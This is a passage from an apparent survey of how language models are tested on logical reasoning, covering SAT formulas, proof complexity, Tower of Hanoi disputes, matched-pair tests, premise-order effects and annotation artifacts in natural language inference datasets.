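The first and last conditions imply that Bob plays jazz, and the second and third imply that he doesn't. If many of the puzzles are like this, adding conditions makes a puzzle longer without making the search much harder. The benchmark controls only the number of conditions, so we can't tell from its scores whether length or search difficulty causes the errors.

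Some newer models score higher overall. Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, tested several on 525 of these puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, scored 93.0%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 92.0%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56.0%. Sun and Meel don't separate long puzzles from short ones, so the gain over o4-mini's overall 89.4% could come from either kind. Very low scores may have nothing to do with logic. Qwen3.5-9B got 14.1%, far below guessing, because more than 80% of its responses contained no answer in the required format.

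### Pigeonholes and parities

The difficulty of an unsatisfiable formula can be measured by the length of the shortest proof that no assignment works. This measure doesn't depend on the formula's length or its clause-to-variable ratio. Proof complexity is the field that studies such proof lengths, usually for proofs restricted to a single rule, resolution. From "A or B" and "not A or C", resolution derives "B or C", because C must be true if A is true, and B must be true if A is false. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when repeated use of this rule can produce a clause with no parts left. The dead ends of a modern solver correspond to steps in a resolution proof, so if every such proof is long, the solver also takes a long time.

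Pigeonhole formulas are the classic hard case. Suppose three pigeons have to fit into two holes, with at most one pigeon in each. There are six variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Three clauses require each pigeon to have a hole, and six more forbid any two pigeons from sharing one. A person can see at once that this is impossible by counting, but resolution has no way to count, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that its shortest proofs grow exponentially with the number of holes.

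Parity formulas, named after the mathematician Grigori Tseitin, are built from a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each line is a switch, and each point has a rule that the number of its switches turned on must be odd or must be even. Every switch belongs to two points, so adding up the counts at all the points counts each switch that is on twice, and the total must be even. If an odd number of points have the odd rule, the total would have to be odd, so no setting of the switches works.

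The smallest interesting case is a triangle with switches $a$, $b$ and $c$ on its sides, where exactly one of the two switches at each corner must be on. Then $a$ would have to differ from $b$, $b$ from $c$, and $c$ from $a$, which is impossible with only two values. As clauses, the first condition is "a or b" and "not a or not b", and the other two have the same form.

The shape of the graph determines how long the resolution proofs are. If the graph looks like a ladder, a proof can be short because it can work from one end to the other, keeping track of only a few lines at a time. If the graph is an expander, meaning that it can't be split into two large parts by cutting only a few lines, every resolution proof is exponentially long. The two kinds of formula otherwise look much alike. Both are easy to solve by adding up the demands, so "hard" here means hard for resolution.

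### What is hard for a solver may not be hard for a model

*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) used this to vary the difficulty of formulas while keeping their clause-to-variable ratio near 2.7. With around 60 variables, the conventional solver Glucose typically hit 5,550 dead ends on expander formulas and 117 on ladder formulas. Verma then asked three language models whether formulas with 12 to 30 variables were satisfiable. The table shows their accuracy as a percentage.

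| Formulas | Correct answer | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, ladder | Unsatisfiable | 38 | 22 | 47 |
| Parity, expander | Unsatisfiable | 18 | 53 | 30 |
| Random, ratio about 6 | Unsatisfiable | 27 | 0 | 2 |
| Random, ratio about 3 | Satisfiable | 92 | 100 | 38 |

Two models did better on the ladders, as the solver's difficulties would predict, and the third did much worse. Averaged over the three models, the difference was less than two points. The random unsatisfiable formulas were the easiest unsatisfiable ones for Glucose at larger sizes, but two of the models got almost none of them right.

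The contrast was smaller than the solver figures suggest, however. Up to 24 variables, Glucose hit only about three and a half times as many dead ends on expanders as on ladders, and the large differences appeared at sizes that Verma didn't use to measure accuracy. The two Llama models also mostly answered "satisfiable", so their scores on unsatisfiable formulas partly measure how often they departed from that habit. (Mistral's 38% on satisfiable formulas has another cause, since it gave no usable answer to 58% of them.)

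If a model doesn't search, there is no reason to expect formulas that need long searches to be especially hard for it. Verma's result fits the view that ordinary models don't search, and it weakens the case for interpreting their scores by how hard the formulas are for a solver. We can't infer much from it about reasoning models such as R1.

Verma also renamed the variables in pigeonhole formulas and shuffled the clauses, which doesn't change the length of the shortest resolution proof. Llama 3.3 correctly labelled all five original formulas unsatisfiable, but only 6.7% of the altered versions. It had probably learned the standard way of writing a pigeonhole formula. It also wrongly labelled as unsatisfiable 18.8% of satisfiable formulas that resembled pigeonhole formulas, compared with 2.1% of random ones of the same size. Llama 4 showed neither effect clearly, so even the shortcut seems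 to vary between models.

Jiang and Cai (2026), in *Beyond Clause Count*, also compared parity formulas built on different graphs, but their result looks like the opposite. Some families remained much harder for language models than others when the number of clauses was the same. But as Verma points out, these families also differed in the number of variables and the length of the clauses. In both studies, the number of clauses was a poor guide to how hard a formula was for a model, and neither study identified a better one.

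### When the model runs out of room

Harder problems usually need longer answers, and every model has a limit on how much it can write. A model that has learned a correct procedure will fail if it reaches the limit before the procedure ends. This objection became prominent in 2025, in a dispute over puzzles outside logic.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size and found that accuracy collapsed beyond a certain point. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $N$ disks has $2^N - 1$ moves, so 8 disks take 255 moves and 15 disks take 32,767.

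*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replies that the puzzle is long but not difficult, since each move follows from a simple rule. When asked only to write a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, the models almost always succeeded, in fewer than 5,000 tokens. This shows that they could state the method, but not that they could carry it out. They may also have remembered the program, since it is a standard exercise for beginners.

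Shojaee and colleagues answer that their models also failed on short puzzles, including a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves. They also removed randomness from the models' choice of words, in case it was causing occasional slips in long answers, but performance still collapsed. The short puzzles answer the objection about length better, since 11 moves fit easily within any limit.

Later tests on the Tower of Hanoi make the objection easier to judge. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used at most 8 disks and allowed 30,000 tokens. No model reached the limit, and the paper concludes that token limits were not the main factor. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) let a model solve the puzzle in stages. The number of tokens it used per request rose with difficulty until the puzzle became too hard for the model, and then fell.

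*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supplied in the prompt the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi. To find the disk for move $n$, the model writes $n$ in binary and finds the last 1. Move 6, for example, is 110, where the last 1 is second from the right, so the model moves the second-smallest disk. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. The model already had the method, so the collapse must have another explanation, such as an accumulation of small errors.

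The logic tests give mixed results too. In Hazra and colleagues' study, the ordinary models could write at least 8,000 tokens, but their answers stayed about the same length whatever the formula's size, so the limit can't explain their failures. A ten-variable search would typically take fewer than 140 tokens in the compact notation of Pan and colleagues' hand-built transformer. R1 writes far more than that per search, but in the failure described above it answered before it had finished, rather than running out of tokens.

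By contrast, Verma's one usable reasoning model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, had a limit of 16,384 tokens and used all of them on every random unsatisfiable formula for which it gave an answer. It got 3.6% of those formulas right. That score mainly reflects the length of Nemotron's searches and is very little evidence of whether they would have succeeded with a higher limit.

### Long proofs without any guessing

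*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on definite clauses about objects and relations. Each property or relation has at most one rule that concludes it, so the model never has to choose between rules. It can work backward from the query, looking up the rule that concludes it and then that rule's conditions, until it reaches stated facts. In half of the problems, the researchers altered one necessary fact so that the query no longer followed.

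A problem's depth is the length of its longest chain of rules. All the models were nearly perfect on shallow problems, but beyond depth 10 most approached 50%, the score expected from guessing. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 67% at depth 20. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came second and scored close to 50% at depth 22.

Most of the models could write up to 64,000 tokens. The Qwen3.5 models, which could write 82,000, ran out of tokens even at depth 10, where a problem is only about 2,500 tokens long. The other models usually answered, and several answered "unprovable" more often as the depth increased. Al-Negheimish and colleagues accept that a higher token limit might have raised the scores.

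Deeper problems were also much longer, up to 62,000 tokens, because most rules have several conditions that need rules of their own. To separate the two effects, the researchers asked four open models questions of different depths about the same texts of roughly 2,600 tokens. When a question needed only a stated fact, the models answered correctly 85.5% of the time, compared with 99.1% when the text was about 130 tokens long. At depth 10, their accuracy on the longer texts was 68.3%. The longer text therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 points even when no deduction was needed, and ten levels of rules lowered it by another 17.

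Al-Negheimish and colleagues conclude that current models have not learned a robust, general way of chaining rules. It is fair to say that the models aren't robust, but GPT-5.5's score doesn't show that it lacks a general method. Suppose a proof at depth 20 takes 2,000 look-ups, which is plausible for a text of this length, and that a model reports "unprovable" whenever it overlooks a fact. If it overlooks one fact in every 1,850 look-ups, it will complete about a third of the proofs. It will also answer every unprovable query correctly, so if half the queries are provable, its overall accuracy will be about 67%.

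GPT-5.5's reasoning summaries partly fit this account. When it wrongly rejected a provable query at depth 22, it typically began the chain correctly and then reported that a fact was missing, although the fact was in the text. But it identified the missing fact in only 34 of its 84 correct "unprovable" answers at that depth. In another 21, it identified a provable fact as missing, and in most of the rest it gave a vague reason or none. If it had only overlooked an occasional fact, it would have found the real gap more often, so in many cases it seems to have stopped the proof early and answered "unprovable" by default.

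## Tests that hold surface statistics fixed

Hard formulas usually differ from easy ones in several ways, so a model's low score on them could have several causes. A more controlled test changes only the logic or only the appearance of a single problem.

The two problems in a matched pair have different answers, so a network that relies only on a feature with the same value in both gets exactly one right. The reverse test keeps the logic the same and changes only the appearance, for example by shuffling the premises or renaming the variables, so the answer should stay the same. Each test catches something the other misses. For example, a network that answers "yes" to every question is consistent when only the appearance changes, but it gets one problem wrong in every matched pair.

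### Making each formula useless on its own

Tests that hold surface statistics fixed predate large language models. *Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?* (Evans, Saxton and colleagues, 2018) introduced one in which a network is given two formulas and must predict whether the first entails the second.

Entailment problems made by drawing both formulas at random contain strong clues to the answer. The premise is more likely to entail the conclusion when the premise is true in few assignments or the conclusion is true in many. In 50,000 such problems, the premise was true in 3.7 assignments on average when the entailment held, and in 10.3 when it didn't. The conclusion had "or" as its main connective in 34% of the entailments and 16% of the other problems.

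Evans and colleagues instead searched for sets of two premises and two conclusions in which each premise entails its own conclusion but not the other one. Here is one of their examples, retold with the guests from the embassy problem:

- "Peru" entails "Peru or Qatar".
- "Neither Peru nor Qatar" entails "not Qatar".
- "Peru" does not entail "not Qatar".
- "Neither Peru nor Qatar" does not entail "Peru or Qatar".

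Each of the four formulas appears in one problem where the answer is yes and one where it is no, so a network that reads only the premise or only the conclusion can't do better than 50%. Comparing the variables in the two formulas still gives a clue, because a conclusion is less likely to follow if it mentions variables that the premise lacks. The average number of such variables was 1.25 for the entailments and 1.60 for the other problems.

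They trained several kinds of network on 100,000 of these problems. The table shows percentage accuracy on new problems like those in training, on problems with longer formulas, and on 100 problems based on logic textbooks.

| Network | Similar | Longer | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the symbols, ignoring their order | 57.1 | 51.0 | 56.0 |
| Transformer | 56.8 | 50.8 | 46.9 |
| LSTM (reads one symbol at a time) | 68.3 | 58.1 | 70.0 |
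| TreeLSTM (receives the formula's structure) | 77.8 | 74.2 | 75.0 |
| PossibleWorldNet | 98.6 | 96.7 | 96.0 |

The transformer, which was small and learned from answers alone, did no better than a network that couldn't tell "if A then B" from "if B then A". Vompa and Tammet's transformer also learned very little from matched pairs until they added written steps.

PossibleWorldNet, which Evans and colleagues designed for the task, follows the definition of entailment. It evaluates both formulas in up to 256 randomly generated "worlds" and multiplies the results, so a single world where the premise is true and the conclusion is false is enough to make the answer no. The network still had to learn what "and" and "or" mean, but its designers had built in the method of checking the formulas across worlds. *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise takes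 its success as a sign of what networks can learn when the right structure is built in.

On the longer formulas, checking 256 random assignments would find a counterexample 97.2% of the time, which is close to PossibleWorldNet's score. On much larger problems, with more than 800,000 possible assignments on average, its accuracy fell to 73.4%. We would expect this from a network that samples assignments.

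### One edit, opposite answers

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested general language models on matched pairs of formulas. They generated random 3-SAT formulas with 3.5 to 4 clauses per variable, where most large formulas are satisfiable, and kept 70 unsatisfiable ones of each size. They then looked for one small edit that would make each one satisfiable. They first tried adding or removing a "not", then replacing one variable with another, and finally deleting a clause.

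A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both formulas correctly. For $M$ pairs, the both-correct rate is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i\,u_i,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the model correctly calls the satisfiable formula in pair $i$ satisfiable, and 0 if it doesn't, and $u_i$ is the same for the unsatisfiable one. (Zhang, Chen and Chen call this the Accurate Differentiation Rate.)

This measure differs from accuracy. On 100 pairs, or 200 formulas, a model that always answers "satisfiable" gets 100 formulas right, so its accuracy is 0.5, but it never gets both members of a pair right. Answering by fair coin flip also gives an accuracy of 0.5 on average, but gets both members right in a quarter of the pairs. The table adds two other cases.

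| Way of answering | Accuracy | Both-correct rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always "satisfiable" | 0.50 | 0 |
| "Satisfiable" at random, 80% of the time | 0.50 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Fair coin | 0.50 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Right on all satisfiable and 60% of unsatisfiable formulas | 0.80 | 0.60 |

A model that can't tell the two formulas apart scores at most 0.25 on average, and less if it favours one answer. A rate below 0.25 is therefore a sign of bias towards one answer, rather than of logic worse than random guessing.

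On the smallest formulas, the both-correct rates were close to 1. With 25 or more variables, the rates of ordinary models were typically below 0.2, while their accuracy stayed near 0.5. GPT-5's both-correct rate was 0.79 with 25 variables. If its errors on the two members of a pair were independent, it would have answered about 89% of the formulas correctly.

With 50 variables, GPT-5's rate fell to 0.35, but about 80% of the runs did not finish. The rate must describe only the finished runs, because about 20% of the runs could not have produced correct answers to 35% of all the pairs. The rate is therefore weak evidence about what GPT-5 would have answered with more time.

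### The bias towards "satisfiable"

In a separate experiment, Zhang, Chen and Chen gave the models formulas with 75 variables and between 3.5 and 5.5 clauses per variable, a range that spans the satisfiability threshold. Most of the 12 models kept answering "satisfiable" throughout, so their accuracy was close to 1 at the low end and close to 0 at the high end. Only GPT-5's answers clearly followed the falling share of satisfiable formulas, but they changed too slowly.

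One possible reason for the bias is that a model can write down a plausible assignment, check it carelessly and answer "satisfiable", while justifying the answer "unsatisfiable" usually takes far more work.

The models did better on 2-SAT, which needs no search. GPT-5 kept a high both-correct rate up to 50 variables, the largest size in this test. DeepSeek's reasoning model dipped at intermediate sizes, and Claude Opus 4 failed almost every pair with more than 10 variables. Random 2-SAT formulas become unsatisfiable at about one clause per variable, so these formulas may also have been much shorter than the 3-SAT ones, which could explain part of the improvement.

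Zhang, Chen and Chen also translated their 3-SAT pairs into vertex cover, which asks whether a limited number of points in a graph can touch every line. The translation doesn't change the right answers, but GPT-5's both-correct rate with 25 variables fell from 0.79 to about 0.27, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. The drop suggests that GPT-5 lacks a general grasp of the logic, but it may instead have failed because the graphs were large. The standard translation creates two points for each variable and three for each clause, so the graphs would have had more than 300 points.

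### Contradictions as loops

In 2-SAT, researchers can control exactly what makes a formula unsatisfiable. The clause "Peru or Qatar" means that if Peru stays away, Qatar must come, and if Qatar stays away, Peru must come. Every clause with two parts gives two such arrows, and all the arrows together form the implication graph. A 2-SAT formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable, one chain of arrows leads from "true" to "false" and another leads back. Four clauses are enough:

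- not Peru or Qatar
- not Qatar or not Peru
- Peru or Romania
- not Romania or Peru

If Peru comes, Qatar must come, and then Peru must stay away. If Peru stays away, Romania must come, and then Peru must come, so no guest list works. If the last clause is changed to "not Romania or not Peru", inviting only Romania works. Such a loop can be any length, and the contradiction depends on every clause, so a model can't find it by reading only part of the loop.

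*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on contradictory formulas built this way. The table shows how often four of the models correctly answered "unsatisfiable", as a percentage.

| Clauses | Llama 3.3 70B | Phi-4-reasoning | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0 | 83.3 | 91.7 | 100.0 |
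| 20 | 18.3 | 41.7 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| 50 | 11.7 | 3.3 | 56.7 | 81.7 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 76.7 |

The models failed in different ways. Llama was strongly biased toward answering "satisfiable", which it did for 88.3% of these formulas across all sizes. GPT-OSS did so for 26.4%, which accounts for all its mistakes, and it never reached its output limit. Phi-4-reasoning wrongly answered "satisfiable" for 33.3% and, judging from the scores, gave no usable answer for about another quarter, so its decline is partly due to output limits.

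The researchers also built three families of satisfiable formulas and asked for a satisfying assignment. In one family, a few variables are free, and each of the others must match a free variable or its opposite. With 50 clauses, GPT-OSS correctly answered "satisfiable" every time, but only 8.3% of its assignments were valid. Llama was right 93.3% of the time but never gave a valid assignment. A model could reach the right verdict without guessing and still give an invalid assignment, because one error among the 25 dependent variables spoils it. But GPT-OSS also called 43% of the contradictory formulas of this size satisfiable, so its perfect score on the satisfiable ones is weak evidence that it can tell the two apart. In another family, 83.3% of GPT-OSS's assignments were valid even with 100 clauses.

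Es-sebbani and colleagues then changed the appearance of the formulas:

- **Order.** Shuffling the clauses affected accuracy in every family, but not always for the worse. It helped when many variables had to match one another.
- **Names.** It made little difference whether the variables stood for party guests, lit rooms or open doors. When the researchers added a copy of 50 clauses with new names, the result was about as hard as 100 different clauses, so the models seem to have gained nothing from the repetition.
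- **Filler.** Adding clauses about unrelated variables lowered scores on all three satisfiable families. It had no significant effect on the contradictory loops, but neither did lengthening a loop from 75 to 100 clauses, so that comparison tells us little.
- **Stories.** Accuracy fell by about 25 points when a language model turned each clause into a short narrative, such as a clue in a detective story.

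The effect of clause order is hard to explain if a model treats the clauses as a set, as a standard 2-SAT algorithm does. The drop in performance on stories is weaker evidence about logic, because a model may just have misread the clues.

### The same premises in a different order

Order also matters for definite clauses. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) adapted SimpleLogic so that every query was provable and a model had to write a completely valid proof. They listed the rules in the order the proof uses them, in reverse, or in various shuffled orders. The table shows the percentage of valid proofs for problems with 12 rules, all necessary. The shuffled orders in the table are unrelated to the order of the proof.

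| Model | Proof order | Shuffled | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.5 | 82.0 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 65.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The hand-built BERT described earlier would give the same answer whatever order the rules were in, because each layer compares all the rules at once. These models often seemed to work down the list. When the next rule didn't apply yet, they invented a fact that made it apply. PaLM 2-L did this in 8.5% of problems when the rules were in proof order and 30.0% when they were in reverse order. Adding rules that the proof didn't need increased the effect of order.

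People find some premise orders easier than others, so an order effect doesn't show that a model has learned no logic. According to *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), reversing the premises significantly reduced fallacies in most of the models tested, and a similar effect is common in people. The direction of the effect varies between models. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested inferences from rules that have exceptions, such as "birds fly". On one type of inference, Code Llama 13B's score rose from 0% to about 80% when the premise about a particular individual came first, while GPT-4 Turbo's score fell.

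Some more recent models seem much less sensitive to premise order. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob" to describe people standing in a line, and asked about the two people at the ends. Reshuffling the sentences changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewording them as "Bob is behind Amy" lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 by another 9 and 11 points. But the original sentences were already in random order, so the reshuffling test compares one random order with another. Chen and colleagues found their largest differences between shuffled premises and premises in proof order, a comparison the newer test doesn't make.

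The task also has a shortcut. If every question is about the two people at the ends of the line, a model can answer from any one sentence that places either of them in front of or behind someone else. Failures on this task are therefore probably failures to find or read such a sentence, not to follow a long chain.

Jiang and Zhai also report how often a model answers both versions of a problem correctly. With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 got 77.5% of the original versions right, but got both versions right only 56.8% of the time. When the two versions have the same answer, a model that always says "yes" gets both right whenever that answer is yes, so its baseline score is 0.5, compared with 0 for matched pairs.

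Reasoning helped a lot. With a high reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 scored 99.9% on the original versions and 99.4% on the reworded ones, for lines of up to 1,024 people. With 2,048 people, its scores fell to 94.0% on the originals and 65.0% on the reworded versions, although it did not reach its token limit. The method of rewording also changed at that size, so length may not be the only cause of the drop.

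In a smaller experiment, Jiang and Zhai used definite clauses with made-up words. Half the queries were provable, and the rest were near misses, in which some rule still concluded the query but one link in the proof was broken. Eight models had to answer without extended reasoning. When problems reached 32 rules, all eight scored within four points of chance on the original wording. GPT-5 got both wordings of a problem right 79.5% of the time with 4 rules, 37.0% with 32 and 27.0% with 128. This fits Vompa and Tammet's finding that open models do badly when they have to answer immediately.

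A network that gives the same answer whatever order the rules are in may still represent that order internally. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 small models look-up problems with the rules in 50 different orders. The more accurate models tended to have internal vectors that separated the orders more clearly. The rank correlation was between 0.62 and 0.86, depending on the task, though the weakest correlation was no longer statistically significant after Tao controlled for model size. This may be because a model needs to keep track of where each rule is to find it. It is reasonable to expect a model to give the same answer in every order, but not to have the same internal vectors.

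### Small changes to published problems

Another difficulty is that a model may have seen public test problems and their answers in training. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi, 2026) made small logical edits to such problems, for example replacing "or" with "and" or "to the right of" with "to the left of". A solver checked whether each edit changed the answer. The paper tested seven open models with 1 billion to 27 billion weights.

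Edits that preserved the correct answer barely changed overall accuracy. After one such edit, Gemma 3 27B went from 81.2% to 82.1% on FOLIO, a collection of English logic problems written by people. But the model's answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 16% of the edited problems, and these changes roughly cancelled out. Some of them may be due to randomness in the model's answers.

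Edits that changed the answer lowered accuracy much more. Gemma's accuracy on FOLIO fell by 23 points after these edits, whereas it rose by about 4 points after single edits that kept the answer. Gemma gave the old answer to 27.5% of the altered problems. Thatikonda and colleagues take this as a sign that models may fall back on known answers. However, FOLIO has three possible answers (true, false and uncertain), so a random wrong answer would match the old one about half the time. Memorisation could explain the retained answers, but so could the new problems being harder for the model.

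*DeltaLogic* (2026) measures two kinds of error. Inertia is the rate at which a model keeps its old answer when an edit should change it, and over-flipping is the rate at which it changes its answer when the edit is irrelevant. Both rates are needed because a model could avoid inertia by changing its answer after every edit.

### What a small edit leaves in place

An edit can remove the obvious clues and leave subtler ones. Some of Zhang, Chen and Chen's edits delete a clause, which makes the satisfiable formula one clause shorter than its unsatisfiable partner. This probably had little effect on their results. With 25 variables, their unsatisfiable formulas have only about six different lengths, between about 87 and 100 clauses. Even if every edit had deleted a clause, a model that classified formulas above some length as unsatisfiable would get both formulas in a pair right only when its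 cut-off fell between their lengths, which could happen for only one of the six lengths.

The risk is greater when a network trains on such pairs, because it could learn all six lengths.

Matched pairs are also unusual problems. If changing one clause makes an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, every solution of the new formula must make the old clause false, since otherwise it would also solve the original. This fixes the values of three variables. Most satisfiable formulas of the same length are less constrained, so a model that guesses plausible assignments, or searches with occasional errors, will probably do worse on the new formula than on an ordinary one. A low both-correct rate on matched pairs therefore doesn't measure how often the model is wrong on typical problems.

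Finally, matched pairs don't remove the effect of length, and they make occasional slips lower the score more, because a slip on either member fails the pair. Comparing problems of the same length helps to separate the effect of length from the effect of the logic. Es-sebbani and colleagues found that a formula with 20 clauses linking variables to one another and 30 filler clauses could be easier than one with 50 linking clauses. Both formulas have 50 clauses, so the number of clauses can't explain the difference.

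## Entailment in ordinary sentences: wording cues and believable conclusions

The largest collections of entailment problems in ordinary English come from people rather than a generator. In this task, called natural language inference, a network reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has about 550,000 such pairs. To build it, researchers showed paid online workers a photo caption and asked for three sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely not true.

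These labels don't mean quite what they mean in logic. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the example from the workers' guidelines, in which the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" is paired with the entailed sentence "There are animals outdoors". The caption doesn't state that dogs are animals or that fields are outdoors, so the conclusion follows only with some world knowledge. The contradiction in the same example, "The pets are sitting on a couch", could be true together with the caption unless both describe the same dogs at the same moment. A theorem prover can't compute such labels from the two sentences alone, because they depend on what a reasonable reader would assume. Training on these pairs therefore rewards a network for using information about dogs and fields.

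### Answering without the premise

Whether a hypothesis follows from a premise depends on the premise, so a classifier given only the hypothesis should do little better than always guessing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier based on which words and pairs of neighbouring words occur, on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later collection that also draws on fiction, letters and telephone calls, it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the same baseline.

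The clues come from the workers' habits. Many workers contradicted a caption quickly by using "nobody", "no" or "never", or by writing that someone was sleeping. For neutral sentences, which might be true, they often added a reason or a purpose. This made the sentences longer, and half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral. Entailed sentences tended to be short and general, with "animal" in place of "dog". The guidelines probably encouraged some of this, since their example turns dogs into animals.

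Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a neural network on ten collections without showing it the premise. On six of them, including SNLI, where it scored 69.0%, it did better than always choosing the most common label. On one collection it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result for systems that read both sentences (80.6%). One question in that collection is whether a judge was aware of dismissing something, and people can often guess the answer from what they know about judges. So a system can score well by using world knowledge, as well as habits of wording, without inferring anything from the premise.

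Networks that are given the premise may still ignore it. To find out how much they do, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test problems into "easy" ones, which fastText had answered correctly without the premise, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI problems and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on the clues, and the drop supports this. But a model that used only fastText's clues would have got every hard problem wrong, so the score of 72.7% means that the best model also got a lot of information from the premise.

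Unlike the inherent features of SimpleLogic, these clues might disappear with a better way of collecting sentences, but removing them afterwards is harder. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in entailed and neutral sentences, so it becomes a clue to those labels. Replacing the workers with language models doesn't solve the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers scored high without seeing the premise on pairs that language models wrote. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did much better on another model's than on SNLI, so the models probably produce some of the same clues.

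### Hypotheses made of the premise's words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for a shortcut that uses both sentences. In MultiNLI, a hypothesis that contains only words from its premise is usually entailed. They counted 2,158 training pairs that fit this pattern and 261 that break it. A network could learn the pattern in three versions, each narrower than the last:

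- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any sentence made of its words.
- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken run of its words.
- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete clause or phrase inside it.

They wrote a test called HANS, made up of 30,000 new pairs, in which each version gives the right answer half the time. The table shows an example of each kind and BERT's accuracy. BERT had trained on MultiNLI and scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test.

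| Shortcut | Entailed | BERT (%) | Not entailed | BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | 95 | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. | 16 |
| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | 99 | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. | 4 |
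| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | 98 | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. | 16 |

BERT answered "entailed" almost regardless of the right answer. On subsequence pairs, it gave that answer for 99% of those that were entailed and 96% of those that weren't. When the subject and object had simply swapped places, as with the doctors and the lawyer, it was never right. People recruited online also found HANS fairly hard, but they scored 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on the rest, so their errors didn't follow the shortcuts.

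A lack of grammatical knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause, because BERT does well on other tests that require telling a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues think training on MultiNLI did too little to teach BERT to use that knowledge when judging entailment. To test this, they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, which enlarged it by about 8%, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%.

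This could mean that BERT had learned what the sentences imply, or just the templates that produced them. When the researchers left some templates out of the added data, BERT still learned to reject many kinds of false inference that it hadn't seen in training. But when they left out the valid inferences from passive sentences ("The authors were supported by the tourists", so the tourists supported the authors), its accuracy on these fell from 100% before the extra training to 0% after it. The added data still contained passive sentences with false conclusions, so BERT had probably learned to reject any hypothesis whose premise was passive.

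BERT was the newest model in that study. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested larger models, including Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, on a task where relying on lexical overlap would also lead to wrong answers. Given "If puddles are bigger than seas", a model had to choose between "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". The first option uses the same words as the premise and is true in the real world, but only the second follows from the premise. All the models were highly accurate on such problems, and about equally so whether the premise was true, false or contained made-up words. These sentences are simpler than many in HANS, so the result doesn't show that the larger models would pass all of it.

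### Believable and unbelievable conclusions

Believability had little effect on one-step comparisons but a large effect on syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises about three groups. Someone who judges a syllogism by whether its conclusion is believable can reject a valid argument or accept an invalid one. For example, "All birds are fish, and all sparrows are birds, so all sparrows are fish" is valid, although its conclusion is false. "All dogs are animals, and some animals are brown, so some dogs are brown" has a true conclusion but is invalid, because the brown animals might all be horses.

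People often judge an argument's validity partly by whether its conclusion is believable, which psychologists call belief bias. In a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard, participants accepted invalid syllogisms as valid about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. They also rejected some valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, but less often.

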